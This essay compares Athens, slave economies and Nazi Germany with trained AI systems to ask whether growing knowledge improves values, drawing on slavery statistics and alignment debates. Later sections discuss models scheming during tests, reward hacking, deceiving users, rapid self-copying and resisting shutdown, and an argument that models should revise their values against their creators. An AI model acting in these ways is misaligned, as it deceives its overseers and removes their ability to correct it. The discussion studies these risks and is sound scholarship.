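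Yakura and colleagues suggest training two copies of a 1930 model further on text up to about 1950, leaving the Second World War out of one copy's text. They propose this to study how people respond to the two models, but it could also show whether learning about Nazi crimes changes a model's views on race or forced sterilisation. Somebody would have to write much of the text for the copy without the war, since nearly everything from those years mentions it, and that copy's answers could not be checked against real history.

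## What the cases share, and what a wider sample of societies shows

The table gives short answers to the five questions for Athens, the slave economies and Nazi Germany.

| Question | Athens | Slave economies | Nazi Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could it do? | Theory of ratios, deep silver mines | Cotton breeding, steam-driven sugar mills | Cancer research, the V-2 |
| What did it do to people? | Enslaved tens of thousands, killed the men of Melos | Enslaved millions | Murdered about six million Jews and millions of others |
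| Did the same people do both? | Mine owners did, mathematicians mostly not | Planters often did | Many doctors and engineers did |
| Which explanation fits best? | A narrow view of who counts | Gain, with false beliefs as an excuse | A narrow view of who counts, and ambition |
| What ended it? | The mines closed, but slavery went on | War, revolt and law | Defeat |

In all three societies, people used technical and professional skill to commit the wrong. Cisterns let slave owners at Laurion wash silver ore in a dry district, new cotton varieties let planters get more out of each slave, and the Nazi T4 programme relied on psychiatrists to decide which patients should die. All three societies also had critics. Alcidamas said that nature had made nobody a slave, Douglass answered the race scientists in detail, and Bishop von Galen denounced the killing of patients while it was happening. These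 critics had very unequal power, since American abolitionists belonged to a movement that helped to elect a president, whereas Galen lived under a dictatorship.

Scientific progress alone ended none of these practices, but some lasted much longer than others. The Nazis held power for 12 years, too short a time to show whether a cruel government would have improved as its people learned more. Virginians kept African slaves for more than two centuries, and Athenians kept slaves for even longer. Science advanced a good deal in those periods, so slavery is better evidence that a wrong can persist while knowledge grows.

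The wrongs also set these societies back to different degrees. Germany lost scientists and workers it needed. Slavery held back schools and factories in the American South, but the planters grew richer. If Athens was set back at all, it was by a lack of inventions, which nobody noticed. A practice that enriches the people who control it will probably last longer than one that weakens the state, though three cases are far too few to establish a rule.

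These cases are also the wrong kind of sample for the tendency claim, because people chose them for having both advanced science and terrible crimes. They show that the two can go together but not how often they do. Adding Stalin's Soviet Union would not help, because it would be chosen for the same reason. An optimist could select favorable cases in the same way. Britain led the Industrial Revolution and freed the slaves in most of its empire in the 1830s, and in October 1943 Danes ferried most of their country's Jews to safety in Sweden.

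### Counting societies with slaves

A fairer test is to choose many societies without regard to the result and see whether the more advanced ones treated people better or worse. Anthropologists have done this for slavery, which is easier to record than cruelty in general.

The Dutch ethnologist H. J. Nieboer published the first large study, *Slavery as an industrial system*, in 1900. The second edition (Nieboer, 1910) sorted tribal societies by how they got their food, leaving out any that Nieboer considered civilised or semi-civilised. Among hunting and fishing peoples, 18 of 88 (20%) kept slaves. The share rose to 44% of the 77 societies that farmed a little, 71% of the 164 that farmed a good deal, and 83% of the 24 that lived almost entirely by farming. Of the 51 farming peoples who also traded heavily, 48 kept slaves.

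These percentages are less reliable than they look, because neighbouring peoples copy one another's customs. Thirty of the 70 hunting and fishing societies without slaves were Australian, and 15 of the 18 with slaves were North American. Nieboer warned against relying on the most agricultural group, since many of its slave-keeping societies lived in the Malay Archipelago and five of them were divisions of a single people. In *The Material Culture and Social Institutions of the Simpler Peoples* (1915), Hobhouse, Wheeler and Ginsberg extended this kind of counting to economic and social institutions in general.

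The *Ethnographic Atlas*, which the anthropologist George Murdock published in 1967, covers many more societies. The online database D-PLACE lists slavery as present in 575 of them and absent in 546. In *The Ecological-Evolutionary Typology of Human Societies and the Evolution of Social Inequality*, the sociologist François Nielsen (2003) sorted 789 of the Atlas's societies by their technology:

| Type of society | Societies | With slavery (%) |
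|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 164 | 11.6 |
| Farming with hoes or digging sticks | 150 | 19.3 |
| The same, with metalworking | 239 | 84.1 |
| Farming with ploughs | 119 | 43.7 |
| Fishing | 57 | 50.9 |
| Herding | 60 | 81.7 |

Slavery mostly increased with technical skill. It became more common as farming developed, then less common among people who used the plough. Excluding the fishing and herding peoples, about 71% of the societies with metalworking or ploughs had slaves, compared with 15% of the less advanced ones.

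The fall among plough farmers surprised Nielsen, because his colleague Gerhard Lenski had argued that ordinary people's freedom kept shrinking until industry arrived. Recent bans by colonial governments probably don't explain the fall, because the Atlas appears to count nearly all the societies that had practised slavery only in the past as having it. There were 303 of these societies, according to D-PLACE.

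The Atlas is of little use for studying industrial societies, and Nielsen's table includes none. No country's law now allows one person to own another, but because this is true of poor farming countries as well as rich industrial ones, a country's own industry cannot fully explain it. Some industrial states, including Nazi Germany, also brought back forced labour on a huge scale.

### What the absence of slavery means

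A society without slaves did not necessarily have better values. Nieboer thought that hunters had practical reasons not to keep them. A captive who can hunt can feed himself while he runs away, and a small band that is always moving can't easily guard or catch him. The peoples on the Pacific coast of North America who did keep slaves had permanent villages, stored food, trade and plenty of fish. Judging societies only by whether they kept slaves would count the Ojibwe, the Sioux and the Montagnais, who lived elsewhere in North America, as decent, even though the Ojibwe and the Sioux killed or adopted their prisoners and the Montagnais generally tortured theirs to death.

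Other people could also do the work that slaves did elsewhere. Many Melanesian islands had little or no slavery, but rich men there bought wives to work in their fields. Gorai, a chief in the Shortland Islands, had between 80 and 100 wives. He told a visitor that he objected to missionaries mainly because they would make him give up most of these women, who grew his food.

Nielsen's figures suggest that something similar happened among plough farmers. They were less likely than the metalworking hoe farmers to have slaves, but 86% of them had social classes among free people, compared with 62% of the hoe farmers. A landless labourer who had to accept whatever a landlord offered was better off than a slave in important ways, since nobody could sell him. But his landlord may have valued him no more than a slaveholder valued a slave.

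### Scarce workers and free land

Nieboer explained the end of slavery by the supply of land. Where anyone could clear a field and live off it, nobody had to work for another person, so a man who wanted workers had to force them. Once all the land had owners, people without any had to look for work. In most of Polynesia and Micronesia the land was already taken, and Nieboer found few slaves there but many poor people whom landlords treated harshly.

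The economist Evsey Domar revived this idea and made it more precise. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), he argues that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all three. If good land is free, a worker can start his own farm and keep everything he grows. A landowner who wants to hire him has to offer at least as much, which leaves the landowner nothing to live on unless he can stop the worker from leaving. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, so it never had a large class of landowners who did not work. Crowded western Europe had free peasants and such landowners by about 1300, but little free land.

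Russia had free land and landlords, and it enslaved its peasants in all but name. From the late fifteenth century, its rulers needed a large army that they could not fund through taxes, so they gave soldiers estates to live on. In 1552 they began to conquer the length of the Volga, and peasants moved there from the centre of the country for better soil, leaving the soldiers with land but nobody to farm it. Peasants were free to move in 1550, but a century later the law bound them to their landlords.

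Domar did not expect technical progress to end slavery. Suppose that in a year a slave grows 100 sacks of grain and costs 40 to keep, while a free worker grows 120 but is paid 90. The owner gets 60 sacks from the slave and only 30 from the free worker, so he keeps slaves even though free workers grow more. If better tools raise the slave's output to 110, the free worker's output to 150 and the free worker's wage to 120, the owner gets 70 sacks from the slave and still only 30 from the free worker. Domar noted that American planters probably used better farming methods than Russian landlords, and defended slavery with much greater zeal.

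Population growth is more likely to end slavery in this example, though Domar noted that the slaves "become free provided they stay poor". If land runs short and the free worker's wage falls from 90 sacks to 50, with everything else as it was at the start, an employer keeps 70 sacks from a free worker's output but only 60 from a slave's. The owner then gains by freeing his slaves and hiring them back.

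In *The Roads To and From Serfdom*, the economist Nils-Petter Lagerlöf (2002) models why slavery rose and fell. Guards produce no food, so a ruler gains from slavery only when farming yields a surplus and there are enough people to make guarding them worthwhile. In the model, population growth first makes slavery profitable and later makes hired labour cheaper. The ruler always chooses the most profitable option, so slavery declines without him becoming any kinder.

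Lagerlöf's best example is the settlement of the Americas. By 1492 slavery and serfdom had died out in most of the more crowded parts of Europe, yet Europeans then built slavery across the Atlantic on an enormous scale. They knew as much as before, but now they had a great deal of land and few people they could get to work it. Low population does not explain where the slaves went within the Americas, however. The future United States and Brazil were about equally sparsely populated, but Brazil took 38% of the slaves and the United States 4.5%. Lagerlöf attributes such differences partly to climate, since sugar needs heat and a lot of labour.

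Domar admitted that his theory had exceptions. The Black Death made workers scarce in England after 1348, but serfdom did not return, and he suspected that the landowners were too divided to impose it. Klein and Ogilvie found more support for the theory in a narrower test. In *Was Domar Right?*, they studied 11,349 Bohemian villages as they were in 1757, all under serfdom, and found that lords used more coercion where there was more land per worker.

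If Domar and Lagerlöf are right, the fall of slavery in the Atlas is very weak evidence about whether knowledge improves values. But their explanation fits the abolitions of the nineteenth century poorly. American slave prices were near their peak in 1860. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire, it paid the owners £20 million, which would hardly have been necessary if they had been about to free their slaves anyway. Enough people who owned no slaves had come to think that slavery was wrong, and the optimist can reasonably ask what changed their minds.

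### The case that knowledge improves values

Aaronson thinks education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He says it widened the range of people they felt for and led to the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and individual rights. He adds that anyone who accepts what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. On that view, teaching people whose values you dislike would only make them more dangerous.

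American history partly supports him. New England had better schools than the South and turned against slavery much earlier. But it had no cotton plantations, so its people had little to lose by condemning slavery. The planters who read the most were not noticeably quicker to free the people they enslaved. Some of the earliest organised opponents of slavery were Quakers, who acted on religious beliefs.

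The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a broader argument in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016). Over the past few centuries, societies with very different religions and histories have moved in the same direction, against slavery, torture and wars of conquest, and towards democracy and equal rights for women. If moral views were only products of local culture or evolution, we would expect them to drift in different directions. Huemer thinks the best explanation for this shared direction is that moral truths exist and people have slowly been discovering them.

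Nathan Cofnas offers a different explanation in *A Debunking Explanation for Moral Progress* (2020). He argues that many people adopt liberal values because they benefit from them, as people without a vote would from votes for all. Richer and better organised societies are also better at suppressing violence, and people who live in safety find it easier to feel for others. Neither process requires anyone to discover a moral truth. Cofnas concludes that the spread of liberal values is not evidence for or against the existence of such truths.

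Power may also have helped to end slavery. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by force in the 1790s, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped to persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. Britain then used its navy and treaties to press other countries to give up the slave trade. So the fact that a hundred countries abolished slavery does not show that each independently discovered it was wrong, just as 30 neighbouring Australian tribes do not count as 30 independent cases.

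Cofnas's reply to Huemer still partly supports Aaronson. If technology makes people rich and safe, and safety makes them kinder, then growing competence indirectly tends to improve human values. That would count against the tendency claim for human societies, whether or not there are moral truths.

Studies of individuals show a similar pattern. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) compared the intelligence scores of about 700,000 Swedish men at conscription with their later criminal records. Men with higher scores were less likely to be convicted of a violent crime. Among full brothers, who share a home and many genes, the link was about half as strong. Schooling seems to matter too. Lochner and Moretti (2004) used differences in when American states raised the school leaving age, and found that extra schooling made people less likely to go to prison.

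The evidence on prejudice is less clear. In surveys, people who score higher on ability tests often express less hostility towards ethnic minorities. But Brandt and Crawford (2016) found prejudice among both high- and low-scoring Americans. The high scorers tended to dislike different groups, such as Christian fundamentalists and big business. The first finding still matters, because disliking big business is less dangerous than disliking a minority with little power.

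A low crime rate is also a poor guide to how people behave when their government wants them to do wrong. Educated people may commit fewer crimes partly because they have careers to lose and are used to following rules. The same habits could make them more useful to a government like Nazi Germany's. The psychiatrists who worked for T4 had many years of education and good careers, and their government asked them to choose patients to kill.

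### How far the link might extend

Human competence and good values are probably somewhat correlated in the modern world. More educated people commit less violence, probably in part because of their education, and the richest modern societies treat most of their own members far better than Athens or the slave states did. The correlation is much weaker over the longer record, in which slavery first grew and later declined as tools improved, and competence has never reliably predicted how a society would treat people it could exploit.

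Whether the link would hold for minds unlike ours depends on what causes it. Most people care somewhat about others before they go to school. In 1788 British abolitionists published a plan of the slave ship *Brookes*, which showed how tightly its owners packed the captives. The plan turned many readers against the trade because they already thought such suffering was bad but had not pictured it. A reader who did not care about the captives would have learned the same facts without turning against the trade.

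Cofnas's explanation depends on human nature in the same way. Safety can make people kinder because they have a capacity for sympathy that fear and poverty suppress. Self-interest spreads equal rights among people who need one another and can harm one another. A mind with no sympathy and no need for anyone's cooperation could become much more knowledgeable without either process affecting it. We can't learn from human studies how such a mind would change, because nearly everyone in them had some sympathy and depended on other people.

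For a mind like that, knowing more about people might even make things worse. Harriet Beecher Stowe's readers wept over enslaved mothers who lost their children, and many came to hate slavery. Overseers also knew about that grief, and they used it as a threat.

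## Where a society is a poor model of a trained AI system

A language model differs from Athens, the slave states and Nazi Germany in ways that affect how dangerous it might be. Some differences mean that AI is less dangerous than the comparison implies. Others suggest that an AI system with bad values would be harder to stop than any of these societies.

### One mind or many

In a society, the knowledge and the bad values may belong to different people, as they mostly did with the mathematicians and mine owners of Athens. A language model holds everything it has learned in one network, and it can use its knowledge of chemistry for whatever it is trying to do. People like von Braun, who had both the knowledge and the bad values, are therefore a closer parallel to a model than a whole society is.

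Needing many people also limited what these societies could do, so in this respect they understate the danger from AI. Many German doctors never reported their patients for sterilisation, and in 1879 slaves in eastern Cuba refused to work. An AI system that could do such work itself would need fewer accomplices, and it could multiply quickly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a program can duplicate itself as fast as its software can be copied, and that each copy is mature at once and can start copying itself. With enough computers, the number of copies could double within minutes or hours. A government that wants another thousand willing officials has to find and train them, and some may object on grounds of conscience.

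In *Dialogue*, davidad doubts that a single AI system will end up in control. He says millions of copies of Claude Opus already run at once, and none has much advantage over the others. The other participant, Gabriel Alfour, replies that most of what people know about goodness lies in how they have built their societies, and little in any one person's head. He thinks most individual humans would be terrible with a great deal of power, and so would a society of Claudes. Copies of one model would also be poor at checking one another, since they would tend to miss the same things.

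### Profit and reward

Planters who defended slavery were defending their income. A model has no income, and its nearest counterpart to profit is the reward developers give it in reinforcement learning. Profit influenced planters because they wanted money, but reward changes a model's weights directly, whether or not the model wants to be rewarded. Developers also decide what to reward. They can penalize every answer that excuses slavery, while merchants paid for cotton without asking who had picked it. If developers use this power well, the planters' example is too pessimistic a guide to AI values.

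Yudkowsky objects in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make systematic errors, and that a system which learns to predict their ratings learns these errors too. Random errors would matter much less. If 101 people rate an answer and each independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority will almost never be wrong. But if 80 of them are wrong because they share a prejudice, the majority is wrong too, and adding more raters from the same population only makes the wrong result more certain. William Weaver overlooked this difference when he argued that the errors in the 1840 census would balance out.

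If Mississippi planters had rated a model's answers in 1850, they would have marked down any argument for emancipation. The model would have learned to defend slavery even though, unlike the planters, it made no money from cotton.

Raters also reward what looks good to them, so a system can sometimes score well by deceiving them. davidad thinks something like this has happened in programming, with reinforcement learning rewarding a "cheating personality". A program that passes its tests by a trick earns the same score as one that works.

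Whether the comparison with the planters overstates the danger depends on who does the rating and how much they can see. Either way, a model has one advantage over the planters, in that it loses no money by changing its answer.

### Motives that need not be human

The people who committed these wrongs had ordinary human feelings but withheld them from certain others. An abolitionist could hope to extend those feelings to enslaved people by showing readers the plan of a slave ship, but a model may have no such feelings to extend. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI system does not think in our concepts at all and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If so, bad values in an AI system could be stranger than these cases suggest, because Athenians, planters and Nazis wanted wealth, power, status and safety, which most people can understand.

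Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gave reasons to doubt the comparison in a December 2025 talk about how human-like a safe AI's motives need to be. Natural selection could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A model that has learned from human text already has concepts such as goodness and honesty, and later training can build on them. Even when training goes wrong, the result is often a recognisably human villain. But Carlsmith also quotes a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, in which phrases like "they parted illusions" keep appearing. He finds it plausible that AI motives will be alien in some sense.

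Carlsmith doubts, however, that alien motives must end in disaster. Image classifiers are alien in a small way, because a slight change to a photograph of a gorilla can make one label it a school bus, but they still classify most new pictures correctly. Similarly, a model might behave oddly in some situations without trying to seize power in the few where it could. A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that a classifier doesn't choose its pictures, whereas an agent that searches hard for the best plan may seek out the odd cases where its values differ from ours. Carlsmith agreed this was a reason to worry. He hopes developers can train a system to refuse certain actions, such as resisting being shut down, however good the plan looks.

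Human motives don't guarantee safety either. Lenard and Stark resented the physicists who had overtaken them, and Streicher hated Jews. A model without resentment or hatred would lack some of the worst motives in history, though it could still imitate them, since human text contains plenty of both. Carlsmith adds that a human under the constant supervision and retraining an AI system undergoes would have much to object to, and that a human-like system might react as that human would.

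Because of this difference, history could lead us to overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI systems. The most useful cases are probably people like von Braun, who wanted something harmless in itself and cared too little about who got hurt. An AI system could be like that without having human feelings.

### Testing and retraining

Developers can put a model through thousands of artificial situations, change its training and compare the results. Nobody could safely test how German doctors would behave under a dictatorship, or rerun 1933 with a different medical syllabus. Developers also have more direct control than evolution had. Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution could act on human minds only through the genome, while researchers train the whole of an AI system directly. Carlsmith thinks that developers can learn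 from safe cases how a given kind of training affects behaviour elsewhere, and use this to predict what a model will do in dangerous cases. Human evolution included no such advance test of how people would behave once they had contraception.

The historical cases overstate the danger most clearly because developers can keep adjusting an AI system until its behaviour changes. A planter's neighbours could argue with him or shun him, but they could not alter his brain to make him free his slaves.

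Testing still has limits. Carlsmith concedes that it breaks down if a model is scheming, that is, behaving well during tests to avoid correction. Some current models already recognise many tests as tests. Yudkowsky adds that a system faces certain choices for real only once it can overpower its operators, and that any rehearsal only weakly resembles them. Inspecting the training examples may not reveal the problem either. Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, notes that the examples that led one model to identify as Hitler would have passed a very thorough safety audit.

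German medicine shows how misleading an early test can be. An inspector in 1931 would have found impressive rules on consent, but doctors with much the same training ignored them once a government let them use force.

Carlsmith advises against changing a system's abilities and its opportunities at the same time. He compares this to sending someone you know well into a high-stakes situation, which is riskier if you also give them a drug that makes them more intelligent and alters their mind. A developer can follow this advice by testing a model thoroughly and then giving the same model more freedom, though competition may tempt developers to release a more capable one instead.

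### Reading the abolitionists

A planter in 1850 could have read Frederick Douglass, but not what later generations wrote about planters. A modern AI model has learned from both and will readily condemn slavery, so judging it by the slave states overstates the risk that it would defend that particular wrong.

This is less reassuring about other wrongs. A student who has seen last year's exam answers will do well on that exam even without understanding the subject. To find out whether a model has learned more than the answers about past wrongs, we would want to see it recognise a wrong that most of today's writers accept, and people would struggle to agree on whether it had.

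The answer may also depend on whose writing the model draws on. A reader's comment on *Dialogue* says that early versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, sometimes took the position that dominated in the language of the question. For example, they gave more moralising answers about drug use when asked in Russian. The reader wonders whether models have understood several rival ideas of goodness and present the dominant one as good. This is an informal observation, but period models also reflected the outlook of whoever wrote their text.

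### Have models discovered what good is?

davidad, who directs a research programme on AI safety at the British funding agency ARIA, thinks models have gone further than repeating what people wrote. He has changed his mind about this twice. Until 2012 he believed that a mind superior to humans in every area of thought would be morally superior as well. Then game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, persuaded him that strategic skill could develop without any morality. He still believes that it can. But he now expects alignment to be much easier, because models that learn human concepts on the way to that skill also end up "correcting" them, by which he means finding more coherent explanations.

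He believes that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models learned a "natural abstraction" of good. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it fits how things are. For example, computing integrals takes many tricks, but he would expect aliens to have discovered mostly the same ones.

In a second exchange, with an interviewer known as Vals, davidad argues that the order of training matters a great deal (*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, 2026). AlphaZero learned to win from scratch, and he calls the result a cold, amoral optimiser. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human literature before training them to pursue goals. He compares good values to the bottom of a basin, where anything inside the basin tends to end up. He thinks human culture puts a model inside the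 basin, though still far from the bottom. He puts the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he considers unacceptable.

Alfour doesn't think anyone has found a natural abstraction of good. If people or models had found one, he says, they should be able to settle questions such as abortion rights or what makes one constitution better than another. davidad answers that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral, and he suggests the right to life and the rule of law as early moral results. Alfour replies that these rights come with so many qualifications that we clearly don't understand them.

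Alfour mainly argues that a model can understand our idea of good more easily than good itself. He expects that as models improve, they will get better at meeting our standards and their failures will become harder for us to notice. He also says that Claude Opus often deceives him. davidad accepts that models try to deceive their users, but attributes this to reinforcement learning on programming tasks and to the hostile instructions that companies often give them.

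davidad and Alfour also disagree about the evidence. davidad regained his confidence largely by talking to language models, and he thinks existing benchmarks measure goodness poorly. Alfour warns that a person who spends a thousand hours with anything, whether a model or an ideological group, gradually adopts its way of seeing things. Vendrov argues in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that either the models have fooled one of the people who best understood the risk, or davidad is right and technical alignment is basically solved. The choice is not quite so stark, since even davidad would not trust current models in critical systems without formal checks on their work. One reader of Vendrov's post also doubts that today's good behaviour will survive further changes in AI, and compares current models to a hindbrain that seemed well aligned before evolution added a prefrontal cortex.

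The slave states are a problem for davidad's claim about correcting concepts. Planters knew the concepts of justice and liberty, but they could make their beliefs coherent in more than one way. The *Richmond Examiner* reconciled liberty with slavery by denying that a Black man was a man. davidad could reply that this relied on a false belief, which a better-informed mind would have rejected. That is a good answer to the *Examiner*, but it doesn't work against the Athenians, who mostly knew that slaves were ordinary people and kept them anyway.

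### Would an intelligent mind reconsider its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make an argument that does not depend on human text. They begin with the usual case for thinking that AI could destroy humanity, which has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

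One objection to the argument is that its two premises are both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do with their minds. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of its central word is invalid.

They think the argument fails even if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful, because humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing and a mind with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. If it means only instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful, because such a mind might never look beyond its task, just as a chess program has no information about the world outside the board.

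Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing Go. People who worry about AI suppose that such a program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think about the world in this way could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find the line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

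Dung answers that the program may well have the second thought but need not act on it, like his unmoved writer of ethics papers. A system whose only final goal is to make paperclips will normally have no reason to adopt a better goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a system whose goal is to make paperclips can judge other goals only by how many paperclips they would produce, because it has no other standard until its goal changes. It might still change its goal under pressure. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first system adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The first system agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips.

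Häggström also concedes that his defence would mostly fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but can't rule it out. He admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent mind can have a stable goal like making paperclips.

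The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people revise their goals. Dung replies that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food, and Anna Braude-Heller gave up chances to escape to stay with her patients. His stronger reply is that in many AI systems, developers set the final goals by a process that has nothing to do with the system's own reasoning, and this may not be true of humans.

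If Dung is right about that, the danger is greater than history suggests. The Athenians changed their minds about Mytilene within a day, partly because their own order shocked them. A system with a fixed goal would have reversed the order only if sparing the city served that goal.

It is unclear, though, whether today's language models have a single fixed goal. Alfour says they give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on how people phrase them. A model like that may be easier to persuade than Häggström's paperclip maker, but bad arguments could persuade it too.

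Müller and Cannon's own example supports their argument less than it seems to. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general has a much wider view, but she still wants to win the war. Speer likewise had a view of the whole of German industry, and he used it to find more workers for the armaments factories.

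### When the overseers have the bad values

So far, the worry has been that an AI system might have worse values than its builders. The historical cases also suggest the opposite worry, that a system might faithfully adopt the values of people like the planters.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine that Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with a fixed version of ancient Greek morals. It would still accept slavery today. They argue that such stability could be a great tragedy, and that later generations will probably find serious faults in our own morals, including some that we don't recognise as faults. They suggest that people may one day regard compulsory schooling as child abuse, or think it abusive to let children leave school at 18.

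Random changes to the mind's values would not have helped Archimedes, because nearly all random changes to a moral code make it worse or turn it into nonsense. He also should not have tried to build a "super" version of Greek ethics, because a system that perfected Xenophon's plan for the mines might have reached three slaves per citizen sooner. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what strategy we would want Archimedes to follow if we couldn't tell him what he was getting wrong, since we are in the same position relative to the future.

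"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" compares the problem of building an AI system more ethical than its makers to chess, but offers no solution. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, were much weaker players and could not have chosen its moves, but they could define checkmate. Nobody has a comparable definition of moral progress, so an AI system built by Archimedes would need some way to tell whether the abolition of slavery was an improvement or just a change.

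A similar thought experiment puts a superintelligent AI in the 1800s. Its developers align it with the values of their society, and it allows slavery to continue. By the usual definition of alignment, they have succeeded. The AI's values would depend largely on who developed it, since Frederick Douglass and the slaves themselves also lived in that society, though planters had far more money to spend on building one.

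One hopeful reply is that instructions often refer to things whose nature the system has to discover. An AI told to increase productivity for the benefit of humanity would have to work out who belongs to humanity and what benefits them, and might conclude that slavery violated the instruction. This works only if the system gives more weight to its developers' words than to what they meant by them. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, and he owned hundreds of people during his life. A system trained to do what he intended would have had to choose between the principle he wrote down and his practice of owning slaves.

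Carlsmith suggests that an AI system could behave like a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something abhorrent but not resisting shutdown or retraining. This protects everyone else if the system is the one with bad values. But in 1850 it would have protected the planters, because if the system had refused to hunt runaway slaves, its owners would have retrained it until it agreed.

davidad would give models a way to revise their values, even against the opinions of their creators. He approves of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document describing the character the company wants its model to have, which states that Anthropic doesn't want to force Claude's ethics "to fit our own flaws and mistakes". A system with that freedom might have turned against slavery long before the planters did. But if it had reasoned its way to something worse, and would not accept correction,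 nobody could have stopped it.

Slaveholders never had a workforce as obedient as a machine that does whatever its owners want. They depended on overseers and patrols to stop enslaved people from escaping, and the Civil War drew many of the white men who did this work into the army. If the planters had owned capable machines that obedient, they could have gone to war and left the machines to guard the plantations.
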